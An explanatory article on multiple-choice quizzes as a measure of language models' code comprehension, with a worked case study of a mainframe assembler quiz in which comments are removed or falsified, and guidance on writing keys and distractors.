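# Multiple-choice quizzes as a measure of whether language models understand source code

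## What a code quiz is and what its score stands for

Source code is the text of a computer program, written as instructions in a language that people can read and a machine can carry out. Programmers often add comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025), 91 participants rated code snippets with comments as more helpful than snippets without them. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing, which normally include a lot of source code and discussion about code.

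Programmers now use language models to explain existing programs, find faults in them and rewrite them. This work goes badly if the model misunderstands the program, so researchers want to measure how well models understand code. One common method is to give a model some code with a multiple-choice quiz about it, and to treat the number of correct answers as a measure of understanding. Understanding a program means knowing what it does and why, well enough to predict, explain or change its behaviour. The quiz is a simple method, but it is harder to determine whether the score measures understanding in this sense.

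### The parts of a question and the score

A multiple-choice question consists of a stem, which poses the problem, and a set of options. The correct option is the key, and the wrong options are distractors. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reprints a typical example from a Python course. A short program inserts the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in turn at the front of a list, then prints the list. The options are [1, 2, 3], [1, 1, 1], [3, 3, 3] and [3, 2, 1]. The key is [3, 2, 1], because each new number pushes the earlier ones back. A reader who thought that new items go to the end of the list would pick [1, 2, 3], so that distractor catches a particular mistake.

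*Introduction to concept inventories for medical physics education*, a guide to writing tests for students, recommends building distractors from misconceptions that come up in interviews, because some students are good at recognising a correct answer they cannot explain.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the key. With N questions, yᵢ for the key to question i and ŷᵢ for the model's choice, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, write it as

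accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

where the term after the sum sign is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Thirty correct answers out of forty make 75%.

Some of those answers may be lucky guesses. The chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is one divided by the number of options, or 25% with four options. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) gives 20% for five options and 50% for two. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple model of how luck and knowledge combine. If a test-taker knows the answer with probability k and otherwise guesses at random among five options, the probability of a correct answer is k + (1 − k)/5, so someone who knows half the answers scores about 60%. The model leaves out informed guessing. A test-taker who can rule out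 two wrong options without knowing the answer will beat chance, and the formula will overestimate how much they know.

### Why comprehension needs a proxy

A programmer's comprehension of a program is an internal process, as Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, so researchers have to work with proxies, which are observable things that stand in for it. A proxy consists of a task and a measure. In a code quiz, the task is to answer questions with the program at hand, and the measure is accuracy. One has to judge the two together, because high accuracy means little if the questions are vague or trivial.

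Language models pose the same problem in a different form. An engineer can record every number a model computes while it processes a program, but there is no accepted way to tell from that record whether the model understood the program. So researchers look at behaviour, as they do with people.

Researchers took the quiz method from a long line of experiments on human programmers. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) surveyed 95 of these, published between 1979 and 2019. The most common task was answering comprehension questions (33 studies), followed by working out a program's output (26) and summarising code (22). Seventy of the studies measured correctness in some form. Arvan and colleagues extended the count to March 2026 and found the same order, with 37 studies using comprehension questions. Such questions can be multiple choice. *Faster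 but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on legacy code, tested participants on each feature with seven multiple-choice questions and one open question. Some questions asked them to predict how the application would behave if a given block of code were removed, which is close to what comprehension means in practice.

Research on how people understand code is a less reliable foundation than its age suggests. Wyrich and colleagues found no definition of comprehension settled enough for studies to rely on, so the way a study measures comprehension often serves as the definition. Comprehension questions also involve different kinds of tasks. Of the 111 questions from earlier studies that Arvan and colleagues sorted, 34 required the reader to run the program mentally and 27 concerned the function of the program or of something in it. Others were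 like "How many loops are there?", which a reader can answer without knowing what the loops are for.

Most of the human experiments set out to learn something about code. In one that Wyrich and colleagues describe, professional developers looked for a defect in snippets whose variables were named with full words, abbreviations or single letters, and they found it fastest with full words. The experiment varied the code to see how difficult each version was. A quiz for language models usually keeps the code fixed and tests the reader instead, and a proxy that ranks snippets well does not necessarily rank readers well.

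Prior exposure to the code was seldom a serious worry with human readers, but it is one of the main worries with a language model, because the model's training text may contain the program in the quiz. Only three of the 95 experiments with human readers listed as a criterion that participants had never seen the code before, and 38 used snippets that the researchers had written themselves.

### Why researchers choose multiple choice

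American schools adopted multiple-choice questions more than a century ago as a quicker alternative to essays. According to Kanzow and colleagues, people called these exams "objective" because every answer was plainly right or wrong. The case for using them on language models is much the same. In *Impact of Comments on LLM Comprehension of Legacy Code*, Sabetto, Escamilla and colleagues (2025) quizzed four models on one mainframe program. They chose multiple choice because they considered it non-subjective, easy to automate and quantitative, and they explicitly call accuracy a proxy for comprehension.

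In *CodeMMLU*, Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues (2024) give a fuller argument for multiple choice, based on the defects of the alternatives. If a model answers freely, someone has to judge the answer, and the usual substitute for a person is a second language model, which adversarial text can mislead. If a model writes code, researchers can run it against test cases, but every question then needs runnable code and tests, which limits what they can ask about. Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, runnable code or tests, because a short script can find the letter in the model's reply and compare it with the answer key.

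*AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide for teachers of medical physics, lists the advantages of multiple-choice quizzes: they need few resources, are easy to score, and fit more questions into the same time, which makes the result more reliable. The two drawbacks it lists are that good questions take longer to write and that students can guess. The trade-off looks better for language models than for a classroom, because a researcher who has written a quiz once can give it to any number of models with little extra work. Only the marking is objective, though, since a person or another model still decides what to ask and which option counts as correct.

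The rival formats give up some of this convenience in return for a more direct view of what a model can do.

- In free answering, the model replies in its own words. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues asked for one or two sentences on a function's purpose, a variable's role or an edge case and marked the replies by hand, while *RepoProbe* (2026) draws its questions from real discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub and uses checklists to assess the answers.
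- In output prediction, the model gets a function and a specific input and must state the exact result, which the researcher obtains by running the code. Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reduce this to a yes-or-no check on whether an input and an output belong together.
- In code writing, the model produces a program to order and test cases decide whether it works. HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, is a widely used example.
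- In code repair, the model has to resolve a reported problem in an existing project. SWE-Bench Verified, the benchmark on which *RepoMirage* (2026) builds its experiments, takes both the projects and the problems from GitHub.

### A short history in models

Savelka and colleagues believed in 2023 that theirs was the first study of how GPT models, OpenAI's family of language models, handle multiple-choice questions about programming. Newer models have long since replaced the three the study tested, so its scores are out of date, but its design is still instructive. It used 530 questions from three Python courses. The best model, text-davinci-003, answered 65.5% of them correctly, compared with 23.4% for a crude rule that picks the option whose wording overlaps most with the question.

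The best model correctly answered 77.9% of the questions without code (134 of 172) and 59.5% of those with code (213 of 358). This gap does not isolate the effect of having to understand a program, because the two groups contained different questions, and those with code may have been harder for other reasons, as Savelka and colleagues acknowledge. The mix of question types does not explain the gap, which appears in all four types that occur in both groups, from 80.0% against 43.5% on true-or-false questions to 90.6% against 81.5% on completing a statement. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper's description of its data gives a different split, with 207 questions without code and 323 with it.

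One example from the same study is more revealing than the averages. A program converts what the user types to a whole number, divides it by the number of characters typed, and prints an error message if it has to divide by zero. If the user types 0, which is one character, the program divides 0 by 1 and prints 0.0. ChatGPT explained this program correctly line by line and could write working code that behaved the same way, but then chose the error message as the output. One would expect a human learner to have these abilities together. Savelka and colleagues suggest that training text contains plenty of code alongside descriptions of its purpose but probably little code alongside records of what happens when it runs, so a model might learn what programs are for without being able to trace what they do. They did not test this explanation.

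Later quizzes are much larger. CodeMMLU has 19,912 questions, but more than 11,000 of them test general knowledge of programming, such as the syntax of a language, and only the rest are tasks built around particular pieces of code. The highest score in its published results, 62.36% for OpenAI's o3-mini, is also out of date. *SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) moved from exercises to working software, with 9,072 four-option questions on twelve real Python projects. To answer, a model has to connect two or three separate passages of code. The best of the 15 models tested, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 74.41%, but it was already an old model by then, so its score is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

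### From a score to a claim about understanding

Suppose a model scores 80% on a quiz and a researcher concludes that it understands the program well. That conclusion rests on several assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Adding questions makes the score depend less on luck, but it doesn't fix a false assumption, because that affects the whole quiz.

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer. Elkoussy and Perez used a language model to write their questions and answers, and changed 66 keys after nearly all the models in a comparison group had agreed on a different option.

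The answers also have to come from the code. A model may instead remember the program or its documentation from training, or pick up a cue in the wording of the options. This is a current concern for larger projects. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) criticises recent benchmarks for including many questions that a model can solve without looking at the code, and *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) runs its questions under three conditions to separate reading code from remembering documentation.

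The questions also have to represent the program and the kinds of understanding that matter. In the output-prediction results of Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was right on 78.33% of 300 functions, but on 93.52% of the structurally simple ones and 52.78% of the complex ones. Without the 72 complex functions, the same model would have scored about 86%. A quiz writer who prefers tidy, easily checked questions may make a similar selection without noticing.

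Finally, the ability behind the score has to carry over to other tasks. People usually need a model to explain a program to a new colleague, find the fault that stops it running, or change one part without breaking another, and rarely to choose between four options about it. ChatGPT's mistake with the zero shows that a model can explain code well and still answer a question about it wrongly, and the reverse may also be true.

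## A full example: comments in a mainframe assembler program

The mainframe quiz by Sabetto and colleagues is small enough to follow from beginning to end. The team works at MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, and has a practical interest in the subject. According to MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025), some federal computer systems are more than 60 years old, and agencies spend almost 80% of their IT budgets on operations and maintenance. Anyone who wants to replace such a system first has to find out what it does, and it may apply decades of laws and regulations.

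Some of these systems use assembler, a language in which each line usually corresponds to one machine instruction. An instruction might only copy a number from memory, compare two numbers, or jump to another line if they are equal. The purpose of a passage is hard to see from such small steps, so comments matter more than they do in a modern language. In an earlier study, *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*, the same team (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) counted 7,097 comments in the 13,344 lines of zFAM, a file manager for mainframes that Walmart has published. A medical records module in MUMPS, another old language, had only 235 comments in 5,107 lines.

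Old systems often have inaccurate comments or none at all, so the team wanted to know how well a model understands assembler code and how much that depends on the comments.

### Why the team turned to a quiz

The earlier study had shown how hard it is to judge a model's grasp of assembler in other ways. Diggs and colleagues had four models write comments for existing code, then asked experts to grade the comments for truth, readability, completeness and usefulness. The five assembler reviewers all had extensive mainframe experience, some of it spanning decades, but they agreed poorly. Their agreement on the four qualities ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.65 to 0.89 for the reviewers of the MUMPS comments.

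The team tried automatic measures of code complexity, reading difficulty and similarity to the original comments, and none correlated above 0.34 with any of the experts' ratings. MITRE concluded that current performance measures don't match experts' judgments of quality and are unsuitable for evaluating it.

A multiple-choice quiz avoids both difficulties, at least on the surface, because the experts only have to agree once, on the answer key.

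### The program, the quizzes and the models

The quiz is about L8WAIT, a single module of zFAM. Sabetto and colleagues prepared six versions of the module that differ in their comments. The main comparisons involve a version with comments, one without any, one with 20% of the comments false, and one with all of them false.

Two assembler experts helped develop and vet four quizzes. The basic quiz had 20 questions and the advanced quiz had 37. The other two were adaptations, with 37 and 20 questions, for the versions with false comments. Some adapted questions required the model to spot comments that did not fit the code.

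The team gave the quizzes to Claude 3 from Anthropic, GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta and Mixtral from Mistral. Each model ran three times. The team also gave the advanced quiz without any code, to see how well a model could score from the questions and options alone. The scores below are averages.

| What the models received | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code with comments | Basic quiz | 96% |
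| Code with comments | Advanced quiz | 90% |
| Code without comments | Basic quiz | 84% |
| Code without comments | Advanced quiz | 84% |
| No code | Advanced quiz | 75% |
| Code with 20% of comments false | Adapted quiz | Little different from code without comments |
| Code with all comments false | Ten questions shared with another version | 61%, against 73% |
| Code with all comments false | Questions on spotting false comments | 84% |

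The comments added 12 percentage points on the basic quiz and 6 on the advanced one, a little over two questions in each case. Because the quizzes are short, the percentages make these differences look more certain than they are.

On the advanced quiz, the models scored 84% when they were given L8WAIT as bare assembler and 75% when they had no program to read. The instructions added only 9 points, or about three questions out of 37, which makes the 84% less impressive. Possible reasons for the 75% include clues in the quiz's wording and memory of the published code.

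### Comments can contain the answer

Sabetto and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that comments help a model understand legacy code. This is plausible, since a reader who learns from a comment what a register holds can then make sense of the next ten instructions. But comments could also raise the score without helping the model understand the instructions any better.

Suppose an assembler program subtracts one from a counter and jumps back to an earlier line unless the counter has reached zero. The programmer has written "retry if the file is busy" next to the jump. A quiz question asks what the loop is for, and one of the options is "to try again when a file is unavailable". The model can match the comment to that option without working out what any of the instructions do. Without the comment, the question is much harder, because the model has to trace the loop and work out what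 the program does on each pass. The model's score drops even though its ability to read assembler hasn't changed.

This example is invented, but the quiz has features that could produce a case like it. The comments, questions and options are all in English, while the instructions are in a notation that the models probably saw much less of in training. A comment that explains what a passage does will often answer a question about that passage's function.

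The scores fit this explanation fairly well. Without comments, the models scored 84% on both quizzes. Adding comments raised the score on the basic quiz by twice as much as on the advanced one, as one would expect if comments tend to state basic facts outright and seldom settle more involved questions. This isn't proof, because comments that helped the models follow the code could also have helped more with simple questions, and there is less room for improvement as a score approaches 100%.

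*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), which studies other programming languages, presents *Documentary*, a tool that writes documentation meant to describe code accurately and completely. Models predicted a function's output 12.8% to 24.5% more accurately with this documentation than with documentation written by people or by a simpler tool. A model needs a function's code less when the text describes more of what the function does.

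The 96% and the 90% are the right figures for judging whether a model can answer questions about a well-commented program. Using the comments is arguably legitimate, since human programmers read them too. But MITRE is interested in systems whose comments may be missing or wrong, where a model has to work from the instructions. The score without comments is a better guide to that ability, and the baseline for it is the 75% that the models achieved with no code.

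Average scores would rise under either explanation, so they can't show which is right, but two fairly easy tests could. In the first, the experts mark every question whose answer appears in a comment, and the experimenter compares the effect of comments on those questions with the effect on the rest. If comments also raise scores on the rest, they are probably helping the model understand the program. In the second, the experimenter keeps the comments and deletes the instructions. If the model still scores around 90%, it didn't need the instructions to do so.

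Diggs and colleagues point to earlier evidence that comments in the input make little difference to what code-generating systems produce, so it is also not obvious that comments should help. One possible reason for the contrast with assembler is that a short function in a modern language already has descriptive names and a visible structure, so a comment repeats much of what the code shows. In assembler, the comment may be the only written record of the code's purpose.

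### The basketball simulation

If the models were relying on comments, the versions with false comments should lead them to wrong answers.

In the most extreme version, Sabetto and colleagues replaced the comments in L8WAIT with comments describing a basketball simulation. The instructions still did the same work for a file manager. On ten questions that applied to both this version and another, accuracy was 61% with the basketball comments and 73% in the other version. These questions seem to have been harder than most, since even 73% is below the averages for both original quizzes.

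So the models used the comments, and false ones lowered their scores. They did not rely on the comments entirely, or they would have scored much lower than 61% when every comment described a different program. The answers they still got right could have come from the instructions, or from whatever let them score 75% with no code.

The models scored 84% on the questions about spotting false comments. These questions should be reported separately from the other ten. The average of 61% and 84% is about 73%, which happens to match the score on the shared questions before it fell, so a combined score would hide the effect of the false comments.

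The team also asked the models to summarise the program. With the false comments in place, models described L8WAIT as a basketball simulation. This is perhaps the study's most informative result, and it did not come from the quiz. Getting the program's entire purpose wrong is a failure of understanding that a quiz score of 61% does not convey. It is stranger given the 84%, because the models could usually tell that a comment was false when a question raised the possibility. When they had to describe the program without such a warning, they accepted the comments as true. An engineer who asks a model what an old program does will normally give no such warning.

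Sabetto and colleagues suppose that a human reader would notice such a mismatch, but they did not test this. They are probably right about comments on a basketball game in a file manager. People are less reliable when the comments are less absurd. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether a statement about what a function guarantees was correct. Comments generally did not improve their accuracy. Comments that left out part of the guarantee made them less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment.

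Models scored about the same on the version with 20% false comments as on the code with no comments. If accurate comments are worth 6 points or more, models should have scored noticeably better on a version in which four-fifths of the comments are still true. The false comments may have cancelled the benefit of the true ones, but the adapted quiz also had different questions, so the study doesn't show whether that happened or whether models can tolerate a moderate number of errors. This matters in practice because comments in old code are usually partly wrong. The experts in the earlier study gave the original comments in zFAM an average of 7.31 out of 10 for truth, although their poor agreement makes that figure rough.

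Real comments can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. A programmer might raise a limit from five to ten and forget to update the comment, which then looks sensible but is false. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested a related case, using comments that were generated from faulty code and so described the fault as if it were intended. These comments did not help models repair the code and sometimes misled them.

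A larger experiment suggests that the 12-point fall is not peculiar to L8WAIT. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the comments in short Python programs with new ones that contradicted the code. They asked 17 models to predict the exact output, so there were no options to choose from and no true comments to copy. When the models answered directly, the false comments lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on average. Misleading messages in print statements, which put text on the screen without affecting the result, lowered it by 13.3 points. The models were evidently responding to English text wherever it appeared in the program. The effect of the false comments varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 6 to 7 points, depending on the set of programs, and GPT-4o-mini lost 19 to 22.

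### What the study leaves out

The paper says that two experts helped vet the questions, but it does not describe how they did so or report how often they agreed on the answers. Agreement among assembler experts can't be taken for granted, since it was poor in the team's earlier study. These answer keys may still be right, because it is easier to agree on what an instruction does than on whether a comment is useful.

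The quiz also has no human score for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 84% on uncommented code is good. An experienced assembler programmer might get every question right, or might miss the same ones as the models because the questions are unclear.

Sabetto and colleagues present their findings as preliminary. To address some of the gaps, they plan to test more code, automate question writing, and shuffle the order of the options in case models favour certain positions. Testing more code is the most important of these, because all of the results come from one module, and another program with differently written comments could give quite different results.

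Claude 3, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral were already behind the best available systems when the paper came out in 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. Their scores are therefore almost useless for judging what a model can do with assembler at the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the L8WAIT quiz on newer models.

The team's other work does not fill this gap. In *Can LLMs Replace Humans During Code Chunking?*, Glasz, Escamilla and colleagues (2025) studied how to split legacy programs into pieces small enough for a model to process. They used models from the same four families and judged the resulting documentation without a quiz. MITRE's *IT Modernization Pipeline and Roundtrip Code Conversion*, an undated description of the team's tools, describes a later use of multiple-choice quizzes, which is to help find "hotspots", passages of code that are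 likely to cause errors when a model translates them into a modern language. This use resembles the older experiments on human programmers, which aimed to learn which code is difficult. It would also help to check the method, because one could see whether models translate passages with low quiz scores badly. MITRE says that the technique shows promise but gives no figures.

In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), several newer models scored above 98% on multiple-choice questions about a public Medicare program in COBOL, another language common on mainframes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.4% with the options and 62.3% on the same kind of question without them. If current models did similarly well on the multiple-choice questions about L8WAIT, their scores with and without comments would both be close to 100%, and the quiz could no longer detect an effect of comments.

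Newer models might also be harder to fool. Lam and colleagues found that models were more robust when they wrote out their reasoning step by step. They also found that three models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did better still, but needed two to three times as much text to resolve the contradictions. A current model might well notice that L8WAIT has nothing to do with basketball. A stale comment with only one wrong number would be a harder test.

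## Writing the questions with subject-matter experts

Writing a code quiz takes two kinds of knowledge, and few people have both. A subject-matter expert has a working knowledge of the language or system and knows what the program does, which parts matter to its maintainers and how newcomers misread it. The evaluator, who runs the measurement, knows how to write a question with exactly one defensible answer and how wording can give that answer away. For example, an assembler programmer may never have written a quiz question, and a machine-learning researcher may not be able to tell whether an answer about a mainframe program is right.

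Quiz writers and subject-matter experts together choose the code, list what a competent maintainer must know about it, and draft questions on each point. Then they write the correct answer to each question, cite the code that supports it, and write the incorrect options.

### Choosing the code

The expert looks for code that resembles what the model will work on. Sabetto and colleagues chose L8WAIT because several government systems use the same kind of assembler and have been hard to modernise. The evaluator wants code that fits in a prompt and contains everything needed to answer the questions. These aims can conflict, because real programs depend on other files, while short, self-contained functions are often simple.

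Models score higher on simple code, so the mix of code in a test affects the result. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues showed how much the mix matters with an output-prediction test, which was not multiple choice. They sorted its 300 Python functions by the number of separate paths through the code and by how deeply conditions and loops are nested. A low-complexity function has at most three paths and one level of nesting, while a high-complexity function has at least seven paths or four levels.

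| Complexity | Functions | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | CodeLlama-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 108 | 93.52% | 87.04% |
| Medium | 120 | 80.00% | 69.17% |
| High | 72 | 52.78% | 47.22% |

The overall score is an average of these figures, weighted by how many functions of each kind the test contains. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 this gives

0.36 × 93.52 + 0.40 × 80.00 + 0.24 × 52.78 = 78.33%

The researchers chose the mix of simple, medium and complex functions, which affects the overall score. If 60% of the functions had been simple, 30% medium and 10% complex, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 would have scored about 85%. With those proportions reversed, it would have scored about 65%. CodeLlama is worse at every level, but it would have scored about 78% on the easier mix, which is higher than DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score on the harder one.

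The same effect appears when the functions are grouped by the collection they came from. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 88.75% on functions from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems that supplied no complex functions, and 47.06% on those from BigCodeBench-Hard, where 24 of the 34 were complex. Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the mix of functions will affect the score of any model that does better on some code than on other code. It is therefore sensible to fix the mix before testing any model and to report it with the score.

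### Listing what a maintainer must know

Before anyone writes a question, the expert lists what a person would have to know to maintain the program safely. Without this list, writers tend to choose whatever is easiest to ask about. For a routine that sets a waiting time, the list might include which inputs affect the wait, what happens exactly at a limit, and which other programs would fail if the default changed. The evaluator then decides how many questions each point should get.

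Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) built their test for programmers who use Copilot in this way. The code was 3,818 lines from a web application for sports data. Their questions covered the effect of removing code, what a file's functions are for, which files a programmer would have to change to add an error message, and where to look for the cause of a described bug. An open question asked how three functions work together. Questions on finding bugs and on predicting the effect of a removal were worth four points each out of 15, while those on overall purpose were worth two. This weighting makes sense for maintenance, where a programmer who knows only what the software is for can't do much with it.

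Maintainers' records are another source. *SWE-QA-Pro* starts from 1,687,638 issues, which are bug reports and requests, from 3,468 projects on GitHub. A program grouped issues with similar text, and the groups became the categories for the questions. This is less arbitrary than asking a few researchers what seems important. But issues contain what people noticed and wrote down, so a rule that everyone on a team already knows may never appear in one. For an old mainframe system with no such public record, the expert's memory may be the best source.

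### What a question can ask

The following function is a made-up example. It works out how long a job has to wait.

```
def wait_time(priority, queue):
    t = 5
    if priority > 3:
        t = 2
    if queue > 10:
        t = t * 2
    return t
```

The function sets t to 5, changes it to 2 if the priority is above 3, doubles it if the queue is above 10, and returns the result. Even a function this small can be the subject of many kinds of question. The last column of the table below shows how common each kind was among the 111 questions that Arvan and colleagues collected from earlier studies of human programmers. Two of the researchers sorted these questions independently and agreed well (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

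| Subject of the question | Example | Key | Number among the 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the function for? | Working out how long a job waits | 27, including questions on meaning |
| Meaning of a command or name | What does `t = t * 2` do? | It doubles the waiting time | Included in the 27 |
| Data flow | Which inputs can change the result? | Priority and queue | 15 |
| Output for a given input | What does the function return for priority 4 and queue 12? | 4 | 10 |
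| Internal state | For the same inputs, what is t just before the function checks the queue? | 2 | 17 |
| Effect of a change | For the same inputs, what would the function return if the two conditions swapped places? | 2 | No separate category |
| Surface syntax | How many conditions are there? | 2 | 30 |

Seven of the remaining 12 questions were about whether something would happen when the program ran, such as printing an error message, and five fitted no other category.

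These questions differ a lot in what a reader has to do. The function's name reveals its purpose, so a model could answer the first question from the name alone. To answer the question about swapping the conditions, the reader has to work out that the function would first double 5 to 10 and then overwrite that result with 2. A maintainer does similar work before changing a program.

The type of question also affects the score. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues marked by hand the written answers for 60 of the functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 answered 19 of 20 questions about purpose correctly, 18 of 20 about the role of a variable, and 16 of 20 about edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty list. CodeLlama got 17, 16 and 13. The three types were spread almost evenly across simple and complex functions, so complexity doesn't explain the differences. With only 20 questions of each type,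 the gaps are rough, but they suggest that a quiz made up mostly of purpose questions will inflate the score. According to the researchers, a model can often recognise a familiar overall pattern, but to answer an edge-case question it has to follow a path that programs rarely take.

### Which questions track difficulty for people

Arvan and colleagues also tested which measures of comprehension are reliable. They took eight Java methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code) from large open-source projects. Each method had 18 to 22 lines and could be understood without knowing the rest of its project. They removed comments that could have revealed the answers but kept the original names.

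There is no objective measure of how hard a method is to understand, so the researchers asked five senior software engineers to rank the eight methods from easiest to hardest. They used the Delphi method, a procedure for bringing experts closer to consensus. The engineers first described and ranked the methods on their own. They then read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their rankings, and in a third round they discussed the remaining disagreements in an anonymous forum. Of the 28 possible pairs of methods, the engineers disagreed on the order of 13 after the first round and only four after the third.

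Next, 44 computer science students worked on the same methods. For each one, they described what it does, predicted its output for a given input, answered a question about its syntax and rated its difficulty. One method checks whether a project name is valid. Students predicted what it would return for a particular name, and the syntax question was whether it uses the constant MAX_NAME_LENGTH in a condition.

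The students' times, answers and ratings provided 14 proxies. Each proxy ranked the eight methods, and the researchers compared that ranking with the engineers' average ranking. They used Kendall's τ_b, a measure of agreement between rankings. When there are no ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / 28

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a complete reversal.

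| What the researchers measured | Correlation with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict the output, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to describe what the method does | 0.71 |
| Student's rating of how hard the tasks were | 0.64 |
| Student's rating of how hard the method was | 0.50 |
| Time to read the method | 0.50 |
| Time to decide how hard the tasks were | 0.18 |
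| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Accuracy on the syntax question | −0.37 |

Ranking the methods by the time taken to predict their output put 26 of the 28 pairs in the same order as the engineers' difficulty ranking. Prediction accuracy also tracked the engineers' ranking, though less closely. For syntax questions, neither time nor accuracy tracked it, and the students were if anything slightly more accurate on the methods that the engineers found harder. With only eight methods, the negative correlations could be due to chance, and only the five highest of the 14 correlations were statistically significant. It is safer to conclude only that the syntax questions showed no sign of tracking difficulty. The proxies ranked in much the same order when the researchers used individual engineers' rankings instead of the average.

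This study measured how hard code is for people rather than how well they understand it. Using it to choose questions for a language model assumes that code that is hard for people is also hard for the model, which may not be true. The study's most reliable measure was time, but a multiple-choice quiz normally records only accuracy, and a model's response time depends on its size and hardware.

Even so, the result is a good reason to be wary of syntax questions, because they probably failed for a reason that also applies to models. A reader can find a constant in a condition by searching for its name, but has to follow what the program does to predict its output.

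### Writing the key and the distractors

Suppose the evaluator asks what `wait_time` returns for priority 4 and queue 12, with the options 2, 4, 5 and 10. The key is 4. As evidence, the priority is above 3, so the function sets t to 2. The queue is above 10, so the function then doubles t to 4.

Anyone can confirm this key by running the function, but running it doesn't show what the program is for or why urgent jobs should wait less. For such questions, the expert has to supply the answer and point to the lines or documents that support it. Writing down the evidence also helps catch errors of memory. For example, an expert may recall that the shorter wait starts at priority 3 when the code applies it only above 3. The answer to a question about what the code does must match the code, even if the expert remembers it differently.

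Each distractor is the answer that a reader would reach by making a particular mistake:

- 10 comes from missing the first condition, so that t is still 5 when the function doubles it.
- 2 comes from missing the second condition.
- 5 comes from missing both.

A wrong answer therefore gives some information about the reader's mistake, but it isn't always conclusive, because a reader who applies the two conditions in the wrong order also arrives at 2. The internal-state question in the table of question types can be used to distinguish these mistakes. A reader who overlooked the second condition would still say that t is 2 just before the function checks the queue, while a reader who had the order wrong would say 5.

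Another advantage of these options is that each is the right answer for some input. The function returns 10 for priority 2 and queue 12, 2 for priority 4 and queue 3, and 5 for priority 2 and queue 3. The evaluator can ask all four questions with the same four options, so a model that always prefers one number will get only one of them right. The options also work for testing boundary values. For priority 3 and queue 10, the correct answer is 5, but a reader who takes "above" to mean "at least" will choose 4.

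Good distractors are harder to find for larger programs, because the writer has to know how people misread them. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026), an account of how one test question was developed, describes drawing on known misconceptions, interviewing students and teachers about each question, and checking that the pattern of wrong answers makes sense. For code, the expert can recall the mistakes of new colleagues, and the evaluator can give programmers the question without options and collect their wrong answers. Wrong answers from a language model would also work, but they could make the quiz unusually hard for that model and closely related ones.

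Writers often can't find three good distractors. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* examined university tests and found that only 13.8% of questions had three distractors that worked, meaning that enough students chose them, while just over 70% had one or two. *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions*, a randomised study in medical education, found no significant difference in difficulty between questions with two distractors and questions with three. Those with two had fewer writing flaws (39.8% against 54%). This suggests leaving out a third distractor that would only fill space. However, dropping it raises the score expected from guessing alone to 33%, from 25%, which matters more when a model may be guessing on many questions.

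### Splitting a larger task into questions

Some maintenance tasks are too large for a single question. In code review, one programmer comments on a change that another has proposed, and the author revises the code in response. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReviewQA*, split the job of acting on such a comment into three multiple-choice questions:

1. Does the reviewer want the author to add lines, delete lines or modify them?
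2. Which lines does the comment concern?
3. Which of four revisions does what the reviewer wants?

In one of their examples, a line of Python uses a short formula to produce a list of version numbers from 3.7 to 3.10. The reviewer would prefer the versions written out and thinks 3.11 could be included. The right answers are to modify the code, to do so at line 4, and to replace the formula with a written list that ends in 3.11. Each question comes with the right answers to the earlier steps, so a model that misjudges the type of change can still be tested on finding the right line.

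The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the wrong options. For the second question, every wrong option has as many lines as the right one, so the number of lines doesn't reveal the answer. The sets of lines overlap as little as possible in the easy version and as much as possible in the hard version. For the third question, a language model replaced part of the correct revision with alternatives, and people checked that each result was wrong.

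An incorrect answer can be a poor distractor if it is too easy to rule out. In the version-number example, the three wrong revisions replace the correct one's equals sign with >=, <= or !=. These operators compare two values, but the line is supposed to assign a list to a variable. Anyone who knows Python can reject all three without reading the reviewer's comment.

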